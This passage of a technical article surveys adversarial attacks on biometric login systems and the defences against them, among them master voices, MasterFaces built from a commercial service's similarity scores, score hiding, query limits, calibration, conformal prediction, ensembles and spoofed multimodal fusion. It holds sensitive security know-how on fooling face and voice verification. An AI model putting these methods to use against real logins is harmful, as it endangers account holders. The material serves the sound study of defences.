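Azure's speaker verification, which is closer to a login, was much harder to fool. It rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted only one. Chen and colleagues report a 10 percent success rate because they count only the ten recordings that the system evaluated, but an attacker would have succeeded once in 200 attempts.

Transfer works better if the attacker overshoots the substitute model's cutoff. Between two similar open-source models, the success rate reached 100 percent when the attacker aimed far enough above the cutoff. Between models of different types, it was often much lower, and in one case only 5 percent. An attacker with only a few login attempts can't reliably tell in advance which case applies.

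### Samples that match many people

An attacker who doesn't care whose account they enter can prepare a sample that matches as many people as possible, much like guessing common passwords. This works because some voices and faces are much more typical than others, so their templates lie close to many other people's.

Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, created such "master voices" with full access to a speaker recognition model. They altered a recording to raise its average similarity to the voices of 1,000 people, optimising separately for women and men, then tested it on 1,000 others. At a threshold with a false acceptance rate of 1 percent, a master voice matched on average 69 percent of the women and 38 percent of the men, compared with 2.4 and 0.4 percent for the original recordings. However, the model was fairly weak, as it also rejected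 about 23 percent of genuine attempts at that threshold. High-security face recognition uses far stricter thresholds.

Attempts to do the same with faces, using images called MasterFaces, attracted a lot of attention. But follow-up studies found that the images worked only on outdated models, according to Paik and Hwang's *Casting the Net!*, which appeared at the CCS security conference in November 2026. A MasterFace also depended heavily on the model the attacker made it for. Against an unknown modern system, it was no better than an ordinary photograph of a stranger.

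Paik and Hwang get around this by using a commercial service. Many companies build their logins on such a service and disclose which one they use. The attacker opens an account with the same provider and uses it to compare pairs of their own images. From the similarity scores, the attacker can work out how the service arranges faces, up to an unknown rotation of the whole space. The rotation doesn't matter because it leaves all distances unchanged, and the attacker only needs a few points that together lie close to as many faces as possible. Choosing those points is a standard optimisation problem with good approximate solutions. The attacker then generates an image for each point and tries the images at the login, which returns only yes or no.

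The baseline is an impostor who tries ordinary photographs. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, 30 attempts succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30 ≈ 0.3 percent.

The table compares this baseline with MasterFaces on Rekognition at the same FMR. It gives the percentage of LFW faces matched by at least one attempt.

| Attempts | Ordinary faces | MasterFaces made with a public model | MasterFaces made with Rekognition scores |
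|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.199 |
| 30 | 0.294 | 0.468 | 0.817 |

With 5 or 10 attempts, the MasterFaces from a public model did slightly worse than ordinary faces, which agrees with the earlier negative findings. Those made with the service's own scores succeeded two to three times as often as ordinary faces. Across all the systems tested at false match rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, tailored MasterFaces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as ordinary faces when given 5 to 30 attempts.

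The risk to a particular victim from this attack remains small despite these multiples. The multiple of 9.5 compares 0.076 percent with 0.008 percent, so the attacker still fails on about 1,300 accounts for each one they enter. The multiple of 1.75 is too uncertain to mean much because it depends on only one or two matches among 10,572 faces.

An attacker with a long list of accounts benefits more. With 30 attempts on each of 10,000 accounts, ordinary faces would open about 29 and MasterFaces about 82. The queries needed to prepare the MasterFaces have a one-time cost of about $100. A lenient cutoff makes the attack much more effective. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, 30 MasterFaces matched 5 percent of LFW faces on Rekognition and 12 percent on one open model. The images looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ethnicities, so an operator could not tell from the images which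 users were at risk.

As in the study by Kim and colleagues, the researchers submitted image files and did not attack any company's login. A real attacker would still have to get the images past the camera.

### Hiding scores, limiting queries and detecting patterns

Hiding the score takes away the feedback that FakeBob and the 100-query face attack depend on. Genuine users lose nothing, since they need to know only whether they were accepted. But the operator has to hide the score everywhere. Hwang and colleagues point out that a server may send the score to an app that displays only "accepted" or "refused", and anyone who inspects the network traffic can then read it. An attacker who controls the phone on which the comparison runs may be able to read the score from its memory. Kim and colleagues note that a developer who can see the service's raw responses can still see a score that is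 hidden from users. Hiding the score also does not stop transfer attacks or MasterFaces.

Rounding is a weaker version of the same defence. Suppose the attacker makes Q queries with perpendicular templates, the system rounds each cosine to the nearest multiple of δ, and the exact scores would have allowed a similarity of c. Each rounding error has a variance of about δ²/12, so the expected similarity is roughly

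c² / √(c² + Qδ²/12).

With 100 queries and a c of 0.64, rounding to two decimal places changes almost nothing. Rounding to one decimal place lowers the similarity only to about 0.58, which is still above the cutoffs of 0.52 to 0.55 that Kim and colleagues used for open models. The individual rounding errors are large, but they mostly cancel out. Rounding a commercial confidence score to whole percentages might have a larger effect. Such scores seem to follow an S-shaped curve, so most unrelated faces score close to 0, and rounding would erase many of the differences between them.

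Paik and Hwang suggest that services add random noise to their scores to make it harder to work out how the service arranges faces. If the noise changes with every query, an attacker can average it out by repeating the query. A service could prevent this by always giving the same pair of images the same noise, but every customer who relies on the scores would then get less accurate ones.

Query limits work against attacks that need thousands of queries. A limit of a few dozen per enrolled face would have stopped FakeBob, and most of the 100-query attack at a threshold of 99. It would help less at 80, where success rises much sooner. The limit also has to last, because an attacker who can see scores can collect 100 of them in 20 days if the operator allows five attempts a day and resets the counter every night. A per-account limit doesn't cap total attempts across accounts, which is what matters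 with MasterFaces. Nor can the operator of a login limit queries made through the attacker's own account with the provider.

Detecting query patterns works best against attacks that adapt. Hill climbing and gradient estimation produce long series of nearly identical inputs, which no genuine user would submit. Kim and colleagues cite two studies that detect such series. The 100-query face attack doesn't produce one, because its faces are very different and the attacker chooses them before seeing any score. The attack also uses the same 100 faces for every victim, so an operator who compares submissions across accounts might recognise the set the second time it appears. The same check could catch a MasterFace submitted under a thousand different identities. An attacker could respond by generating a new set for each victim or varying the images slightly.

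An operator can also inspect each input separately. Chen (2022) observed in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* that FakeBob's noise is easiest to find in pauses, where a normal recording has little high-frequency sound. A detector that measured the quietest moment missed at most 0.053 percent of FakeBob recordings and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows about the detector can leave that moment unaltered. Chen therefore proposed also measuring the second-quietest moment, but an attacker who learns of this can leave both unaltered.

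## What calibration fixes and what it leaves open

Calibration adjusts confidence scores until they match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the logins that score 0.7 come from the enrolled user. This gives a cutoff of 0.7 a clear meaning for ordinary traffic. Calibration does little to stop an attacker who chooses the input, because the usual method changes the scores of a two-class gate without changing their order.

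### Measuring the mismatch

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the true class and P̂ is the reported confidence. For a login gate whose score refers to the claimed user, the matching condition is

P(genuine | score = p) = p.

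Few logins share exactly the same score, so testers group similar scores into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean score in a bin and the share of logins there that are genuine, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |share genuine in bin m − mean score in bin m|.

Here n_m is the number of logins in bin m and n is the total. The ten genuine and ten impostor scores invented earlier fall into five bins as follows.

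| Score | Logins | Mean score | Share genuine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.115 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.283 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 0.508 | 0.25 | 0.258 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.712 | 0.60 | 0.112 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 6 | 0.893 | 1.00 | 0.107 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.17, although with only 20 logins much of that could be chance. The scores are not extreme enough at either end. For example, everyone in the top bin is genuine, but their mean score is only 0.89.

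A low ECE does not make a gate useful. If 999 of every 1,000 claimants are genuine, a gate that gives everybody a score of 0.999 has an ECE of zero and admits every impostor.

### Temperature scaling

The most popular calibration method divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The developer chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the true classes on labelled data not used in training.

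Mattei and Loureiro show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) that finding the best temperature T is an easy optimisation problem with a single answer, provided the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration data. If it makes none, the best T is zero, which turns every score into 0 or 1. They warn that this can happen when the calibration set is too small. It could easily happen with an accurate face recognition system, and one simple precaution is to forbid any T below 1.

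Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling after finding that the neural networks of 2017 were overconfident. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the calibration data and raised the network's original ECE to 0.255.

Newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent models on ordinary test images. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But at the two most severe levels of image corruption, it raised the ECE of a model called EVA by 0.018 and 0.034. A gate calibrated on sharp selfies may therefore be badly calibrated for users with poor cameras.

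### Why the error trade-offs stay the same

Let z be the logit of a two-class gate, so that its score is s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). After temperature scaling, the score is s(z/T). Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits, and s always increases with its argument, so an input that scored higher than another before calibration still does afterwards. The calibrated gate accepts at a cutoff of c when

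s(z/T) ≥ c, or equivalently z ≥ T × ln(c / (1 − c)).

For a cutoff of 0.7, this means z ≥ 0.85T. Every cutoff on the calibrated scores therefore accepts the same inputs as some cutoff on the raw scores, and vice versa. Calibration doesn't change the available pairs of false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR), or the equal error rate.

Calibration changes which pair of error rates a fixed cutoff of 0.7 selects. For the 20 invented scores, the best temperature T is about 0.63, which lowers the ECE from 0.17 to 0.12. A calibrated score of 0.7 then corresponds to a raw score of 0.63. The gate refuses one genuine user instead of two but admits two impostors instead of one, so the FNMR falls from 20 to 10 percent and the FMR rises from 10 to 20 percent. Calibrating an underconfident model while keeping the old cutoff therefore makes the gate more lenient.

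Calibrating an overconfident model makes the gate stricter. If T is 2, a calibrated cutoff of 0.7 is the same as a raw cutoff of 0.84. In the earlier linear example, an attacker who starts with a raw score of 0.01 would have to change each pixel by 16 brightness levels instead of 14. The operator could have got the same result without calibration by raising the raw cutoff to 0.84.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, reach a similar conclusion about classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They find that calibration does little to help these classifiers separate right answers from wrong ones if it preserves the order of the scores. Better separation requires a score that ranks the inputs differently.

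With more than two classes, temperature scaling still never changes an input's top class, but it can change how inputs rank by top probability. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has one of 0.40 and three of 0.20. At a temperature of 0.3, A's top probability becomes 0.59 and B's becomes 0.77, because A's second-highest probability is much closer to its highest. If each image were a login attempt by its top-scoring user, a cutoff of 0.7 would now admit B and refuse A. No cutoff on the raw scores could do that, because A's raw top probability is higher. Calibration can therefore improve or worsen the error trade-offs of a softmax model with many users.

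### What calibrated scores are good for

Calibration is valuable when nobody chooses inputs to fool the gate. An operator needs calibrated scores to set a cutoff that weighs the harm of accepting an impostor against the harm of rejecting a legitimate user. Calibrated scores also make monitoring easier. If accepted logins have an average score of 0.98, about 2 percent of them should be impostors, and a much higher rate of confirmed fraud would show that something has changed.

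Guo and colleagues also point out that good probability estimates are easier to combine with other models. Suppose a face model gives odds of 7 to 3 that the claimant is genuine, a voice model gives odds of 9 to 1, and both start from even odds. If the two results are independent given who the claimant is, the combined odds are 21 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. If both models are overconfident and report logits twice as large as they should be, the combined odds become 441 to 1, or 0.998. Each error looks modest on its own, but together they make a 1 in 22 chance that the claimant is an impostor look like 1 in 442.

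### Why a chosen input gets no guarantee

Calibration describes a population of logins. Suppose 1,000 sessions score 0.7 and 700 of them are genuine, so the gate is perfectly calibrated at that score. Attackers then submit 300 crafted inputs that also score 0.7. The share of genuine sessions falls to 700 out of 1,300, or 54 percent, although the model and its scores for everyone else have not changed.

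A single crafted input lowers the share of genuine sessions from 70 to 69.9 percent, which no operator would notice, but the chance that the attacker's session is genuine is zero.

Recalibrating on the new traffic would make the scores match the frequencies again, but only until the attackers sent more inputs or aimed for a different score.

### Attacks that distort confidence

An attacker can also damage calibration without changing any predicted class. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tests four such attacks. An underconfidence attack lowers the score of the predicted class, and an overconfidence attack raises it. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. A random attack moves each score towards a random target. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with an attacker who could see the scores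 but not the model. The model's accuracy was 88 percent throughout.

| Attack | Average queries | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 74 | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 16 | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 73 | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random | 69 | 0.558 | 0.514 |

An intruder at a login needs an overconfidence attack, which raises the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. For example, if the model already mistakes Ben for Ana but with a confidence of only 0.55, Ben has to raise that score to pass the cutoff. An underconfidence attack would lock out genuine users, but the attacker would have to alter their samples. Raising a score is harder than lowering it. From a starting confidence of about 90 percent, lowering it by ten points took 9 queries on average, while raising it by ten took 37. Against a vision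 transformer, a newer type of network, lowering it took 20 queries and raising it took 884.

The overconfidence attack looks the least harmful in the table only because it barely changes the ECE of an accurate model. If a model reports 100 percent confidence in every prediction, its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy. On Caltech-101, another photo dataset, the attack raised average confidence from 0.936 to 0.992 but lowered ECE from 0.035 to 0.028, so an operator who monitored only ECE would have concluded that the model had improved.

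Obadinma and colleagues also tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for the same network on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Calibration with a flexible curve | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Training on ordinary adversarial inputs | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
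| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

The flexible curve gave the best calibration before the attack and the worst after it. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, did best after the attack but would be a poor choice for a login. It raises low scores on the assumption that an attacker has lowered them, so with a fixed cutoff it would admit more impostors.

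*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended these attacks to graph neural networks, which classify an item partly by its links to others. In the paper's example, a fraudster pays trusted accounts so that a fraud detector confidently classifies the fraudster's own account as legitimate. In the experiments, the attacker had full access to the model but could change only the target item's own links. On one dataset, an underconfidence attack raised the ECE of a model with temperature scaling from 0.055 to 0.135.

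They also derive formulas in which the ECE after an ideal attack grows with the model's accuracy. This is right for underconfidence attacks, where a model with K classes ends up with an ECE equal to its accuracy minus 1/K. For overconfidence attacks, it conflicts with the usual definition of ECE, under which ECE shrinks as accuracy grows. Their measurements fit the usual definition better, since no overconfidence attack produced an ECE above 0.09.

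### What certified calibration guarantees

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing any predicted class. They did this by altering each pixel by no more than 2 brightness levels out of 255. They then looked for a limit on how much any attack of a given size could worsen calibration.

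Emde and colleagues' method needs two guarantees for each input: no change up to size R alters the predicted class, and the confidence stays between known lower and upper bounds. Developers can obtain both, with high statistical confidence, by adding random noise to many copies of the input and combining the model's outputs. The researchers used 100,000 copies per image.

They use these guarantees to calculate the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one). In the worst case, the confidence of every correct prediction falls to its lower bound and the confidence of every wrong one rises to its upper bound. For example, if a correct prediction has a confidence of 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.8, and a wrong one has a confidence of 0.6 and an upper bound of 0.7, the Brier score is 0.185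 without an attack and at most (0.2² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.265 with one.

This bound is exact if the two guarantees hold. The worst-case figure for ECE is only approximate, because Emde and colleagues search for it numerically and may miss it. On CIFAR-10, the approximate worst-case ECE of models trained to resist attacks was 0.109 for an R of 0.05 and 0.564 for an R of 1. Training on calibration attacks reduced these figures to 0.100 and 0.471. An R of 1 allows a change of only about 5 brightness levels per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly over the image.

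Certified calibration thus limits an average over a test set and does not ensure that any particular impostor's score stays below 0.7. The bounds on individual scores are more useful for that purpose. If the score for an impostor's photograph has an upper bound of 0.6, no change of size R or less will get the photograph past the gate. But an attacker who submits whole files does not have to stay within R.

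### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate without requiring the scores to be probabilities. In its usual form, it returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90 percent.

The earlier method of setting a cutoff from ranked impostor scores works on the same principle as conformal prediction, which provides a guarantee for new impostors. Suppose the cutoff is just above the tenth highest of 999 scores. To pass, a new impostor must then score among the top ten of all 1,000. If the new impostor is exchangeable with the 999, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, the probability of ranking that high is 1 percent. The FMR, averaged over possible calibration sets, is therefore at most 1 percent.

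A crafted input breaks this guarantee because the attacker has optimised it to rank near the top. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to network traffic, points out that coverage can fall to zero if an attack lowers the true class's probability enough. Coverage can also fail without carefully computed noise. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models were shown unanimous wrong answers from their peers. Coverage fell from a target of 90 percent to between 61 and 74 percent for three of the four models, even though each model was calibrated separately.

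One response is to calibrate on attacked samples. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that a suitable attack on the calibration data can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths at test time. For a login, the operator would set the cutoff from the scores of optimised impostors. This can lock out most genuine users. In the earlier linear example, the cutoff that accepted 10 percent of optimised impostors also accepted only 10 percent of genuine users.

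Other methods add random noise to the input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs just one noisy copy, but its guarantee holds only on average over the noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break the guarantee, so a login system would have to draw fresh noise for every attempt.

A developer can also limit how fast the model's output changes with its input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with such a limit to calculate how far coverage can fall under attacks of any given size. For a two-class gate, suppose that changing the input by a distance of ε never changes the logit by more than Lε. If the operator raises the logit cutoff from t to t + Lε, an impostor who passes after such a change must have had a logit of at least t beforehand. The FMR under attack is therefore no higher than the ordinary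 FMR at the old cutoff. However, the stricter cutoff rejects more genuine users, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than ε.

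## Combining several models

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision. Unlike temperature scaling, this changes the order of a two-class gate's scores, so it can lower the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) at the same time. It helps much less against an attacker who knows about all the models, because one altered input can often raise all their scores.

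### Four ways to combine scores

Combining models helps only if they differ. Developers can use different types of model, start the same network from different random weights, or train each model on a different random sample of the data. In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016) trained three types of classifier 100 times each on resampled data and had all 300 vote on whether a fingerprint was fake. The combined vote was right 84 percent of the time on a dataset where the best entry in an earlier competition had scored 68.8 percent.

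Suppose three face models give an input scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20. The mean is exactly 0.70, so the input passes a cutoff of 0.7 even though the third score implies odds of 4 to 1 against a match. A majority vote also accepts it. A unanimity rule, which requires every score to reach the cutoff, rejects it. A system that abstains when the models disagree would make no decision, because the scores are too far apart.

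Averaging logits instead of scores is even more lenient here and produces a combined score of 0.82. Logits also have no upper limit, so a single model can override the rest. If two models output 0.01, an output of 0.999992 from the third still raises the combined score above 0.7. With averaged scores, the third model can contribute at most 1, so the other two must average at least 0.55 for the combined score to reach 0.7.

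The next table assumes that each of three models refuses 3 percent of genuine users and accepts 1 percent of ordinary impostors, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Genuine users refused | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 3% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| Unanimity | 8.7% | 0.0001% |
| Any one model is enough | 0.003% | 3% |

A majority vote lowers both error rates. Requiring all three models to accept stops nearly every impostor, but it refuses 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7 percent of genuine users if the models' errors are independent. In practice the errors overlap, since all three models are likely to reject the same blurred selfie. If the models always refused the same genuine attempts, the unanimous rule would refuse only 3 percent of them, but overlapping errors on impostors would also make it less secure than the table indicates.

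Averaging helps for a similar reason. The mean of n independent scores with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n, so genuine and impostor scores overlap less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below ρσ², however many models the developer adds.

Ensembles can also give better uncertainty estimates. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell popularised a simple version called deep ensembles. They trained the same network several times from different random weights and averaged the probabilities. Such networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three networks give a stranger scores of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.20, the mean is about 0.60, so a cutoff of 0.7 rejects the stranger. But the models in an ensemble don't always disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The random forest that accepted 78 percent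 of random vectors as faces was an ensemble of 100 trees.

### One input against several models

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives the usual argument for ensembles as a defence: an attacker has to deceive most of the models, which is much harder than deceiving one. It also points out that the individual models are often vulnerable, which limits the whole ensemble.

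An attacker with access to the models can attack them together. If the system averages three models' scores, the gradient of the average is the mean of the three gradients, so the attacker can optimise the combined score as if it came from a single model. A vote has no useful gradient, but the attacker can optimise the average instead and submit the resulting input to the voting system.

The earlier linear example shows how large a change this requires. The model had 10,000 weights of plus or minus 0.01, and an impostor who started at a probability of 0.01 had to change each pixel by 14 brightness levels to reach 0.7. Suppose three such models each give the impostor 0.01, and the signs of their weights are unrelated. All three signs agree for about a quarter of the pixels, and two of the three agree for the rest. If the impostor changes each pixel in the direction that raises the logits of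 at least two models, each model's logit rises half as fast as it would if the impostor had targeted that model alone. The impostor then needs a change of 28 levels per pixel. Because this change raises all three logits about equally, it works whether the system averages the models' outputs, takes a majority vote or requires all three models to accept.

The required change grows roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated models. If the models had identical weights, 14 levels would still be enough.

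Models trained on similar data for the same task usually learn many of the same features. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble of models with the same architecture, where a standard gradient attack found inputs that fooled all of them. Mixing architectures and choosing between the models at random stopped that attack, but a stronger one, the standard four-attack package AutoAttack, reduced the mixed ensemble's accuracy to slightly below the average of its members.

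### Ensembles of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of every component and measured how large a change to the input each attack needed.

The combination most like a login that requires every model to agree used 21 classifiers of handwritten digits. One covered all ten digits and the other 20 specialised in subsets. Its designers expected that an attacker could not fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once. He et al. chose a random target digit for each image and optimised the change to the image against all the relevant classifiers together. On every image, they got those classifiers to agree on the wrong digit. The average change was 81 percent larger than for a single classifier, but still small.

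Another combination ran one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raised an alarm if the results differed too much. Attacks by He and colleagues again succeeded on every image. On digits, the attacks needed a 23 percent larger change than against the colour reduction alone. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they needed a smaller change, 0.60 compared with 0.95, probably because the search against the colour reduction alone had not found the smallest possible change.

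They also combined three unrelated detectors of adversarial inputs and raised an alarm if any of them did. Fooling this system required changing the input only 60 percent more than fooling the model with no detectors. Two of the detectors were neural networks, and the third was a statistical test. Inputs built to evade either neural-network detector also evaded the statistical test more than 90 percent of the time, so the test added little protection against them. Only about 20 percent of the inputs that evaded the statistical test also evaded each neural-network detector.

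Later ensembles looked stronger until other researchers tested them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, including three ensembles. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each ensemble still classified correctly under attack.

| Ensemble | Original evaluation | Tramèr and colleagues |
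|---|---|---|
| Models that each learn a different yes-or-no task | 57% | under 5% |
| Models trained to give diverse predictions | 48% | 0% |
| Majority vote of three models with different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The first ensemble's code took logarithms in a way that made the gradient numerically unstable, so Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations. The original test of the second ensemble used an attack with only ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy from 48 to 26 percent, and using 250 steps cut it to 10 percent. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

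Tramèr and colleagues attacked the majority vote by optimising the average of the three models' probabilities. This target was not ideal, since an attacker needs only two votes, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent, with pixel changes less than a third as large as those in the original test.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Lakshminarayanan and Stanislav Fort proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a more elaborate ensemble inside a single network. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and derives a separate prediction from each of several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions. It rescales them so that no layer or class dominates, and takes the third-highest value for each class instead of the mean, which prevents one extreme prediction from deciding the outcome.

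Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that CrossMax and the random noise mostly hid the gradient. They attacked a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then submitted the altered images to the real defence. The table shows the defence's accuracy on 100 test images as they improved the attack, with image changes limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

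| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack on the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using the better of this attack and a second one left accuracy at 11 and 14 percent, so the defence retained a little robustness. Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their own work, because Fort found a bug in the first version of their report that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

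More recent work has not settled the matter. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) introduces an ensembling method that withstood AutoAttack inputs built on a substitute model. The paper claims robustness only against such transferred attacks and describes attackers who adapt to the defence as an open challenge. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

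Most of these tests count any wrong class as a success, which makes them easier for the attacker than a login. But an intruder who submits a whole file isn't limited to 8 brightness levels, so even an ensemble that doubles or triples the required change may not keep them out.

### Faking one trait out of two

An attacker can fool a system that combines a face with a fingerprint by faking only one of them, although the system seems safer than three face models because it appears to require faking both. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) showed this in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* by simulating an impostor who presents their own face and a perfect copy of the user's fingerprint. According to Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, this dramatically increased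 the false acceptance rate of two common ways to fuse the scores, a weighted sum and a product of likelihood ratios.

The likelihood ratio rule is optimal against ordinary impostors if the score distributions are known, but it can still accept a fake. Suppose a fingerprint score is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, while the face score is 20 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The combined ratio is 10,000/20 = 500, which passes a threshold of 100. Accepting the user is reasonable if all impostors are ordinary, because they almost never have the right fingerprint, so a poor photograph is the likelier explanation for the low face score. But if an attacker gets the same fingerprint score with a fake, the rule accepts them despite the low face score.

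A perfect copy is the worst case, so Akhtar and colleagues also simulated poorer fakes, using scores from 517 people. They set one system's threshold to accept 1 percent of ordinary impostors. It accepted more than 50 percent of impostors with fake fingerprints once the mean and spread of the fake scores had moved just over 15 percent of the way from those of impostors to those of genuine users. Faking the face did less damage because the face scores separated people less well and so had less influence.

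Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two new fusion rules. One extends the likelihood ratio to include the probability that somebody has faked a trait, and the other uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of a strict yes or no. Both take into account how hard each trait is to fake, and both resisted fakes better than traditional rules in the team's experiments. However, the designer has to supply an estimate of that difficulty. Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledged in a follow-up presentation, *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, that until then people had rated it subjectively, for example as low, medium or high, or inferred it from a system's performance.

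In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) tested fusion rules against physical fakes, including fingerprints moulded from silicone and gelatin and faces shown on paper or a screen. They created artificial users by pairing faces and fingerprints from different people, and set each threshold to refuse 2 percent of genuine attempts. The table shows the average percentage of impostors accepted.

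| Fusion rule | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 23.2 | 15.3 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
| Minimum (both scores must pass) | 3.8 | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0 | 37.8 | 3.1 |
| Extended likelihood ratio of Rodrigues and colleagues | 0.4 | 49.8 | 4.0 |
| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 0.0 | 17.9 | 19.1 |

The extended likelihood ratio did worse than the ordinary one against these fakes. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to its overly pessimistic assumption that a fake scores exactly like the real trait. The results for fake fingerprints had standard deviations of 12 to 28 percentage points between runs, so small differences between rules mean little.

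The minimum rule did worst against fake fingerprints, although it is the only one that explicitly requires both traits to pass. That requirement makes it more likely that a genuine user is refused. To refuse only 2 percent of genuine users, Biggio and colleagues had to set the common cutoff so low that 3.8 percent of ordinary impostors passed, while the other rules in the table accepted almost none. A separate cutoff for each trait might do better, because the operator could then keep the more accurate matcher strict.

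### When another model adds real cost

Adding more models of the same kind helps little. *DVERGE* (2020) tested two earlier methods for training diverse ensembles against an attacker who had full access to the models and could change each pixel by up to 0.02, or about 5 brightness levels. Going from three to eight models raised accuracy under attack from 0.4 to 4.9 percent with one method and from 0.3 to 9.4 percent with the other.

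Combining models is more useful when they fail on different inputs. *DVERGE* trains for this directly, and *TRS* (2021) does so by encouraging different gradients and smoother models. In its own tests with inputs transferred from other models, *TRS* kept more than 25 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a change of 0.06, while every competing ensemble fell below 6 percent. The attack still succeeded against *TRS* on most images. For a face login, a model whose geometry differs strongly from that of public models, like the one that held the 100-query attack to 0.13 percent, would probably make a better second member than another standard network.

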